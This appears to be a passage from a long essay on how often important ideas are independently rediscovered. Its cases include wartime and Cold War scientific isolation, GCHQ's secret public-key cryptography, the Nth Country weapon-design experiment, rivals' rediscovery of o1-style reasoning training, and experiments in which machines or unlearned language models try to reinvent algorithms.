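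- **The complete Transformer (2017).** Other researchers had many of its parts, but no other team is known to have independently combined them in the same way.

Ideas with only one known discoverer, such as batch normalization, may not be true singletons, since publication may have stopped others who were close to the same idea. Nobody has searched for rival discoverers of these ideas as hard as historians have searched for the forerunners of backpropagation. But batch normalization addressed a recognized problem, used common tools and was easy to test, so those conditions do not guarantee that a second discoverer will come forward.

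A fairer estimate would start, as Potter did for historic inventions, with a list of important methods that were not selected for having several inventors. For instance, a researcher could search for independent versions of every component of a current language model. The result would still depend on how finely the researcher divided the model. The Transformer as a whole was invented only once, but some of its components, such as residual connections and attention, have earlier versions.

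Substitutes would also be worth recording. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that replaced step-by-step processing with convolutions and attention. Like the Transformer, it could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which made good use of GPUs. Without the Transformer, researchers would still have had this system and a strong reason to keep improving it. It is uncertain whether it would have led them to a model that scaled as well.

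## Rediscovery across closed borders and in secret research

Most searches for an idea end once it is published, so open science rarely shows how long others would have taken to find it independently. Wars, closed borders and official secrecy provide better evidence, because people on one side of the barrier keep working without the idea and historians can later compare what each side found. But no barrier was complete, and the two sides were not always looking for the same things.

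### The First World War

In 1914 the First World War split the world's scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the split using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926, and German mathematicians missed the international congresses of 1920 and 1924.

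Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% of its prewar level, relative to research from the author's own country. Most scientists had probably not seen the newer work. Anger is a less likely explanation, because scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, and the result changed little without chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused the most resentment.

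The two camps' research topics also diverged. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles, treating two titles as similar if their words tend to appear in the same contexts. Relative to papers from home, the closest match from the enemy camp became about half a standard deviation less similar. Matches from foreign countries in the same camp showed no significant change, and neutral countries' topics did not diverge from the rest. Leaving out chemistry again made little difference, so weapons research does not explain the divergence.

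The two camps' paper titles grew less alike, which shows that the isolated scientists turned to different questions. If each camp had quickly found whatever the other was finding, the titles should have stayed more alike. But a title gives only a paper's subject, so the drift doesn't show how fast the camps would have answered the same questions.

Changes in output are more informative. Before the war, US biochemists relied heavily on German research. The other camp received 32% of their citations to top papers, and most of those went to German work. US biologists relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. If the missing results had been easy to reproduce, output should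 have fallen less. However, some of the drop could reflect time that scientists spent reproducing those results, and journals still arrived eventually, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen over several decades.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet officials opened letters to and from America and required mathematicians to get permission to publish abroad. Earlier, in 1936, a political campaign had accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals, among other things. After that, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian.

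By the late 1980s, American and Soviet mathematicians had very different specialties. Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics they published only 6 for every 100 American papers, partly because working with sensitive data was politically dangerous. Other differences came from who happened to start a school. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold attracted talented people in Moscow to probability and the mathematics of motion. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same in America for the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces of any dimension. Borjas and Doran write that the Soviet Union never replicated this American work because it had no similar founder.

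When the Soviet border opened, American researchers found results for which they had no equivalent. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse also rose, to about 40% above their earlier trend. This second increase is the better evidence, because new work by émigrés cannot explain it.

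This fits the low rates of duplication in ordinary science. If two countries were completely separate for 40 years, produced ideas at a steady pace and had a 2.5% chance each year of rediscovering any given idea, about 63% of one country's ideas would still be unknown in the other at the end. With a 10% chance each year, the share would be 23%. Clancy suggests testing this directly by taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that stayed behind the border and looking for American equivalents. That would be more useful than citations or anecdotes because it would separate important ideas from minor ones.

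Researchers on both sides did find some of the same important ideas. Cook in Toronto and Levin in Moscow each reached the founding result on hard computational problems, and Soviet and American control theorists both developed mathematics closely related to backpropagation. Borjas and Doran also found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive after the émigrés arrived, and they found no evidence that mathematics as a whole grew much. Clancy raises the possibility that the best Soviet ideas had already reached the United States or that Americans had found equivalents. Borjas and Doran give more weight to another possible explanation, a shortage of jobs and journal space.

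More research also crossed the border than the 63% estimate assumes. American societies and publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, though people did not always read them. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. The two countries had similar instruments and made the same measurement within about two years of each other. Diaconis's problem lasted ten times as long, in a subject that few Americans were studying.

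### Public-key cryptography

Secret research can give more exact dates. Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. In public-key cryptography, the recipient instead publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the key that decrypts it. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the idea first and kept it secret.

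In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the armed forces struggled to supply secret keys in the 1960s. Everyone, including him, thought secret keys were obviously necessary, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He then came across a wartime Bell Telephone report that proposed protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line. The listener knows the noise and can subtract it, but an eavesdropper cannot. The two callers need no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

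One night in bed, Ellis asked whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within minutes he had proved that it could, using three enormous lookup tables. The recipient puts a secret number into the first table and sends the result to the other person, who uses it with the second table to encrypt a message. The recipient decrypts the message with the third table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has all three tables cannot work backward. Ellis wrote this up in January 1970, but nobody could build such tables, and he says his number theory was too weak to find a substitute.

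Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product *N*. To encrypt a message *M*, which is also a number, the sender computes

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. With the primes 3 and 11, *N* is 33, and the message 2 becomes 2^33 mod 33, which is 8. The recipient recovers it by computing 8^17 mod 33, which is 2. Finding the exponent 17 is easy for someone who knows the primes. With large primes, an eavesdropper who knows only *N* has no known practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

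In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published essentially the same method, now called RSA after their initials. They let the recipient choose the encrypting exponent, whereas Cocks always used *N*. Ellis considers the differences superficial.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. They openly agree on a base *x* and a modulus *q*, and each chooses a secret number, *a* for one and *b* for the other. The first sends *x*^*a* mod *q* and the second sends *x*^*b* mod *q*. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, mod *q*, and both get *x*^(*ab*) mod *q*. With *x* = 3, *q* = 17 and secrets of 7 and 6, they send 11 and 15 and both get 8. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same scheme in 1976, except that they required *q* to be prime.

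| Idea | In secret | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | At least 3 months |

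The last gap is uncertain because, by Ellis's account, Williamson wrote the scheme down long after he thought of it. His note also came two months after Diffie and Hellman had raised the possibility of public-key cryptography at a conference, so his priority depends on Ellis's memory, while a dated report supports Cocks's.

It is unusually clear that the two groups worked independently. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the GCHQ work, which the agency made public only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. But within each group, the discoveries built on one another. Cocks and Williamson knew from Ellis that a solution existed, and Rivest's team had Diffie and Hellman's paper. GCHQ took nearly four years to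 get from Ellis's proof to a practical method of encryption, while outsiders took ten months from the first public proposal. One likely reason is that GCHQ's problem was restricted to people with security clearance, while any mathematician could work on the public one.

The GCHQ group did not find everything the outsiders found. Ellis says nobody there anticipated a scheme based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which items add up to a given total, though such schemes turned out to be weak. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that the group did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because they were trying to secure a military. He also says they did not see their method as a solution to the problem of managing keys, but this conflicts with Ellis's account, which begins with that problem.

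For about six years, an assumption that seemed too obvious to question protected GCHQ's secret at least as well as its security rules did. Few people outside government worked on cryptography. It is also uncertain how many other secret discoveries were made independently elsewhere, because historians can count a secret discovery only after somebody releases the records. Schneier notes that the NSA, the American agency, might have had public-key cryptography before the British told it.

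### A weapon designed from public sources

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Declassified records from the National Security Archive (2025) describe this project, the Nth Country Experiment. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

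The physicists could use published literature and Livermore's computers, but not classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the committee's facial expressions could not reveal whether they were on the right track. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three. They could have finished sooner with the simpler kind of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, but they chose a plutonium implosion weapon, partly because it was a more interesting problem. After their final briefing, James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them that their design would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

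The result is striking because wartime Los Alamos had some of the world's best physicists and needed several thousand staff. But Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos physicists had not been sure of, and they had two decades of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, though the details remain secret. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

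The physicists also had only a design. A country that wanted to build it would have needed a reactor and processing plants, estimated to cost $60 million, and several hundred people to run them. The physicists considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way a hydrogen bomb design could be.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Having a design might therefore not be enough to make a weapon. In their view, if all the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense, and making them again would be more like reinvention than copying.

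Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* offers the Soviet bomb as evidence. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave the project top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Much of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay makes the missing skills seem harder to acquire than they were. Britain is a clearer example because it also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

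These findings are compatible with the Livermore result. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Livermore tested whether a few capable people could derive a design, and the Soviet and British projects show how much work remained after that. Training a neural network also takes unwritten skill, such as noticing early that a run is going wrong. But someone can usually correct a software mistake and try again the same day, which a bomb designer cannot do. Such skills should be quicker to recover for small models than for the largest, whose training runs can take months.

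### Reasoning models after o1

When a company sells a product made by a secret method, its rivals are in much the same position as Dobson and Selden. The rivals know that the method exists and can see what it achieves.

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the full reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

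On January 20, 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, models of the same kind as OpenAI's o1, each with a report explaining how the company had trained it. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and k1.5 scored 77.5%. DeepSeek reported 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and released it just over four months after that o1 preview.

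Both companies used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They had a language model, already trained on a large amount of text, write several solutions to each problem. A program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. Training then made successful solutions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Nobody had to write out the correct reasoning, because the model could find useful steps itself as long as some of its attempts succeeded.

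DeepSeek gave each attempt *i* a reward *rᵢ*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compared it with the other attempts at the same problem:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct, then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training changes the weights in the direction

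Σᵢ *Aᵢ* · ∂ log *p*(*yᵢ*)/∂*w*,

where *p*(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to solution *yᵢ*. This raises the probability of the correct solution and lowers the others. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Moonshot subtracted the average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the scores in this example would be 0.75 and −0.25. Both companies also limited how much an update could change the model. The formulas differ only in detail, so they count as the same method.

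DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, which shows that most of the gain could come from the rewards. At the time, many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on a more elaborate method, such as searching a tree of possible steps or training a second model to grade every step. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success, and Moonshot said it had managed without them. DeepSeek's failures are good evidence that it did not have OpenAI's method.

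On January 28, 2025, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement matters because OpenAI has never published o1's method, so outsiders cannot compare it with DeepSeek's. Chen could, and he had little to gain from conceding that a rival had caught up. But he said only "some" of the ideas and did not list them, and he had no way of knowing everything DeepSeek's researchers had seen.

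### How independent the rediscovery was

DeepSeek and Moonshot certainly knew that such a model was possible, and OpenAI had also disclosed that it used reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. Some information had leaked even earlier, in July 2024, when Reuters reported on the project under its code name, Strawberry. A source compared it to STaR, a method published in 2022 that trains a model on whichever of its own solutions reach the right answer.

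Most of the parts had also been published. In January 2024, researchers at ByteDance described training a model on mathematics problems with a reward for reaching the known answer. In February, seven months before o1's preview, DeepSeek published its method of scoring each attempt against the others in its group, though a trained model set the rewards instead of a simple check. In November, the Allen Institute for AI described the general approach and named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." These common sources make the short gap less surprising, as with flow matching. The o1 model added a convincing demonstration that the approach worked at scale.

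Researchers who change jobs can take a method with them. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and in mid-2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on o1, so any similar method at Meta after that would be weak evidence of rediscovery. DeepSeek is a stronger case for rediscovery because more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, according to a 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had studied at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Facebook, but that was years before o1. There is no public evidence that anyone took OpenAI's training method to either company.

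Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to rule out. It can give a company a similar product without the method that made the original, so a comparable score is poor evidence that a rival has rediscovered that method. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion weights, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on solutions from R1, it scored 72.6%. Also in January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a model called s1 on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 beat the preview version of o1 on AIME.

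OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. *Nature* published a reviewed version of the R1 report that September. DeepSeek had told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found that this underlying model sometimes stopped to reconsider its work even before reinforcement learning. It could have learned to do this from text written by people, by other models or by both.

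The argument has since widened to Chinese AI in general. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. None of these sources is neutral, and they may be describing different companies and models.

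Distillation may explain part of how well a Chinese model performs, but it cannot explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot could publish a working training algorithm, because o1's answers do not contain one. R1-Zero is the strongest evidence of independent derivation, since its gains came from rewards for correct answers. R1 is best described as a largely independent derivation by people who knew that the goal was reachable and roughly where to look.

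### Later cases

Other companies also followed o1 quickly. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google did the same in December, both before DeepSeek published its method. Neither company explained its training in enough detail at the time to show whether it had found the same method. Reasoning models released after January 2025, including those from Anthropic and xAI, provide little evidence about rediscovery because their makers could read DeepSeek's report.

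In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The models wrote proofs in ordinary language, which are harder for a program to check than a numerical answer. Both companies kept most of the method secret. In November DeepSeek matched the score with DeepSeekMath-V2 and published its approach, which was to train one model to grade proofs and another to write proofs that would get good grades. The gap was again about four months, but this time nobody from the leading companies has confirmed that the ideas were the same.

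Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that both companies had systems capable of proving the theorem, but the companies could have trained those systems with quite different methods.

In all these cases, a company announced a result that its rivals wanted to match. A company could also keep a cheaper training method secret. Without an announcement, its rivals might not know that a better method existed, and might not look for one. GCHQ's lead of three to six years is a closer parallel to that situation than the four months after o1, although far more people work on machine learning now than worked on cryptography outside government in the 1970s.

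## Experiments in which machines rediscover algorithms

Nobody can rerun the 1960s to see how often someone would have found backpropagation, but researchers can repeat a machine's search as often as their computing budget allows and control the information it starts with. The hard part is keeping the answer out of that information. Some experiments build programs from elementary operations. Others start with a language model and try to remove its knowledge of an algorithm.

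### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete machine learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with three parts. Setup assigned starting values, Predict turned an input into a prediction, and Learn was given the correct answer and changed the stored values. The programs were built from a list of up to 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying, taking a sine or picking the larger of two numbers. The list excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

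The search imitated natural selection and started from a population of empty programs. At each step it discarded the oldest program, picked about ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually made one random change to the copy. The change could add or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole part or alter one argument.

Useful programs were rare. Even for linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to data, only about one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written one. On another simple task, the figure was one in a trillion. At 10,000 programs per second, a single processor core would take about 17 minutes to try 10 million programs and about three years to try a trillion. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage was larger on harder tasks because it could build on programs that were partly right.

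Real and colleagues tested whether evolution could invent a neural network by using "teacher" networks with random weights to label the data. With a single teacher, the evolved program contained the teacher's formula, with its weights as constants. With as many as 100 teachers, no fixed set of constants would work, so the program had to learn the weights, and evolution produced code for backpropagation.

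The evolved program corrected the hidden weights exactly as backpropagation does, which was the part that had stopped researchers in the 1960s, but it made a mistake with the output weights. For example, in a network with one hidden unit that passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0, if the input is 1, the hidden weight is 0.5 and the output weight is 2, the hidden unit puts out 0.5 and the network puts out 1. If the correct answer is 0, the error is −1. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the output weight, the unit's slope (here 1) and the input, which gives the hidden weight a correction of −2 before scaling by the step size. The evolved program did the same. The correction for the output weight should be the error times the hidden unit's output, or −0.5, but the evolved program used the unit's slope instead of its output and got −1. This mistake can change the size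 of the correction but never reverses its sign.

But the search in this experiment, like Simon's lunch guests, started with a good description of the answer. It could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and each part of the program had as many instructions as the same part of the known solution. The data came from networks of the kind that Real and colleagues hoped to find. The search found backpropagation for two-layer networks, not the general rule. Because the programs had no loops, evolution would have had to discover each additional layer separately.

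A second experiment removed most of this help. The search could use 58 operations in Predict and Learn, program length could vary within the search's limits, and the task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. Each run used 10,000 processes, typically for five days, enough to test roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs at the reported speeds. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better than an ordinary two-layer network on pairs of objects that the search had not used.

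When the search had more freedom, its best program reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size versions of the images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. The program made two noisy copies of the input and combined them through a single table of weights instead of using hidden units. It therefore used gradient descent without sending errors back through a hidden layer.

A third set of experiments comes closest to measuring a rediscovery rate. Real and colleagues started from the evolved network and repeated the search 30 times under each set of conditions. The search found the same idea much more often when the conditions made it useful. With only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs added random noise to the hidden units, a technique related to dropout, but with 800 examples none did. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrank over time, compared with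 3 of 30 when training could last ten times as long.

The programs processed one example at a time, so whatever the problem, they could not have discovered ideas such as batch normalization, which needs averages over a group of examples. Real and colleagues acknowledge this as a bias that remained despite their efforts to avoid bias.

### Later searches

Later systems have found far better algorithms, but they started with more built in. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, searched for a new reinforcement learning rule. Instead of random changes, it used a second network that set targets for game-playing agents. The researchers improved this network by sending gradients back through the agents' learning. The resulting rule outperformed every existing one on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well in environments not used during the search.

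DiscoRL is good evidence that machines can find learning rules that people have missed. It doesn't show how quickly they would recover backpropagation, because the search depended on it. AlphaEvolve, another 2025 system from Google DeepMind, has a similar limitation. Its language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test picks out the improvements. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known general method, from 1969. But its models had learned from the published work on that problem. Testing whether such models could have found the 1969 method would require leaving it out of their training data.

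### Making a language model forget an algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, could reinvent 20 standard algorithms after unlearning, which is further training meant to stop a model from recalling a chosen piece of knowledge. The algorithms included Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, Euclid's for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices.

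Unlearning each algorithm took two stages. To get examples of the model being unable to answer, Zhao and colleagues first replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in questions about it and let the model respond. They then put the real name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these exchanges.

The second stage used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, which scores each answer relative to others to the same question. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Each answer began with a statement that the model remembered the algorithm, so that training could not succeed just by teaching it to open with a refusal. Training also included ordinary mathematics and programming examples to preserve the model's other skills.

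The model then received a programming problem and a request to invent an algorithm that would solve it within a certain running time. It could run code and revise its work for up to 20 rounds. After each failed submission, a copy of the same model explained what had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials at each of three hint levels (no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description) and checked every accepted program by hand.

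The table shows the percentage of the 20 algorithms that each model recovered at least once, followed by its average success rate per trial.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95%; 81% | 50%; 30% | 65%; 39% | 100%; 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85%; 38% | 30%; 7% | 45%; 13% | 80%; 47% |
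| Gemma-4-12B | 100%; 80% | 55%; 35% | 70%; 41% | 100%; 73% |

Of the 20 algorithms, there were nine that no model recovered without hints. Difficulty explains most of the pattern. A competitive programming site gives low difficulty ratings to typical problems for 12 of the algorithms, and there was only one of these that no model recovered. No model recovered any of the six with higher ratings or the two with no rating.

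The exception among the easy algorithms was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the value that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adding 1 when the next value matches the candidate and subtracting 1 when it doesn't. When the counter is 0, the next value becomes the candidate. For the list A, B, A, A, the counter goes 1, 0, 1, 2 and the final candidate is A. The program takes only a few lines, so a short algorithm can still be hard to think of.

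Strassen's method is harder. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices is to cut each into four blocks and multiply pairs of blocks eight times. Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications by first adding and subtracting blocks. One of the seven products is

(*A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂)(*B*₁₁ + *B*₂₂),

where *A*₁₁ and *A*₂₂ are the top-left and bottom-right blocks of the first matrix, and *B*₁₁ and *B*₂₂ are those of the second. Because the same trick works inside each block, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8. The work grows as *n*^2.81 instead of *n*^3.

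The task asked for a running time of *n*^(log₂ 7), which nearly reveals the number of multiplications. Still, no unlearned model found the method without step-by-step instructions. This is weaker evidence that the models cannot reinvent it than it seems, because neither Qwen model could produce it without hints even before unlearning. Only Gemma went from succeeding in 61% of trials to succeeding in none.

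Failing all 128 trials also doesn't rule out a small chance of success. A model with a 1% chance of success per trial would fail all 128 about 28% of the time (0.99^128), but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 trials. Some recorded successes were rare too. Gemma recovered Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect a network, in only 3% of trials.

More feedback had a different effect than more attempts would have. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate was 21% with no feedback, 30% with feedback from a copy of itself and 37% with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases. Feedback helped the model complete approaches it could already find, but did not lead it to new ones.

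In one transcript of an attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, the model first submitted code that treated all roads as equally long, then tried a slower known method, which ran out of time. In the fourth round it noticed that it could repeatedly scan the unvisited points for the nearest one, which is the algorithm's central idea. In another transcript, it kept submitting the slower method. After failing to find the faster method that the problem described as possible, it had concluded by the twentieth round that the required running time might be a mistake.

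### Leftover knowledge and damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the unlearned models' success rate as a rough upper limit on their ability to reinvent an algorithm, because the models probably retained some knowledge of it. They tested the models with about 50 questions per algorithm. On average, 90–96% of the answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm, but for Dijkstra's algorithm only 72–82% did. Gemma recovered that algorithm in 88% of trials without hints, up from 52% before unlearning. Since forgetting can't explain this improvement, some of the apparent reinvention was probably recall.

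Unlearning could also have made reinvention harder, in which case the results would not be an upper limit. The judging model, which awarded the rewards, was told to fail any correct description of the algorithm's central step, even one presented as a fresh derivation. Unlearning therefore penalized the model being trained for working out the idea as well as for remembering it.

Zhao and colleagues used only conceptual questions for unlearning, not programming tasks, and step-by-step hints brought the models' success rates close to their original levels. This shows that the models could still write the programs, but not that they could still think of the central step, because the hints supplied it.

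Unlearning damaged other abilities too. Gemma's average score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest fell from 82% to 68%, and its score was 46% after it unlearned a method for reversing a text transformation used in compression. The Qwen models lost 3 to 4 points on average. Zhao and colleagues made each model unlearn each algorithm only once, so it is unclear how much the results would change if they repeated the unlearning.

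A separate test did not change the models' weights, so they kept their knowledge of the algorithms, but it prevented them from writing the algorithms' names. It included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights. Average success fell by 23 percentage points across four models. On Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, the success rate of the two smaller models fell to zero, while the larger ones still succeeded in 38% and 63% of trials. The larger models depended less on names to recall algorithms, but the test doesn't show whether they could derive an algorithm they had never seen.

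### Models that stop at a date

Training new models on text that leaves out the chosen algorithms would be cleaner than removing them from a trained model. Zhao and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive. A simpler version is to leave out everything written after a certain date. For example, researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained Ranke-4B, a small family of language models, on text from before dates such as 1913. They built it mainly for studying the past.

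An early cutoff date removes too much knowledge to simulate the loss of a single machine learning method. A model trained on no text from after 1959 would not know the adjoint method, but it would also know nothing of modern programming languages or later mathematics. People who lost the method today would still have everything else researchers have learned since. The model would also be less capable because there is much less old text to learn from. It could still help show whether people in 1959 were close to backpropagation.

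A recent cutoff avoids these problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which are AI models that predict how an environment will change. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, and the study compared these with papers that people published between January and August 2026. Two of the six language models dated from before 2026, so they could not have seen the later papers.

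In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity between a proposal and a paper by dividing the number of earlier works both cited by the number cited by at least one of them. If each cites 10 works and they have 4 in common, their similarity is 4/16, or 25%. The researchers matched each proposal with its most similar paper and each paper with its most similar proposal, then combined the results, so a set of proposals could not score well by covering only a small part of a field.

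The other comparison split each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each part, a language model judged whether any of the five proposals most similar to a human paper agreed with that paper. Rare agreements counted for more, with a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that part. For example, the type of contribution would have a weight of 1 if half of the papers matched on it, and the research plan would have a weight of 4 if one in 16 did.

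The agents' proposals matched the 2026 human papers about 26% as well as those papers matched one another on citations, and 18% as well on ideas. The papers' own match with one another on ideas was only 11–14%. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but seldom used the same approaches or research plans. The agents still fell short when they produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

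Most of the agents' proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker ideas rather than good ones that nobody had published yet. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals got the lowest ratings. Prior exposure to the human papers does not seem to have inflated the matching scores, because the two models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones did.

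The human level is a demanding standard, however, because some of the agreement among human papers comes from earlier papers influencing later ones. A paper from August could build on one from January, while the agents saw nothing from 2026. At least some of the models were also fast, inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rather than their makers' strongest.

The agents also had to choose their own problems. Someone looking for a lost method would often know what it had to do, which narrows the search. The results are most relevant to methods that nobody knows are missing, because a machine would have to pick both the right problem and the right approach to find one.

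### Frontier systems on open problems

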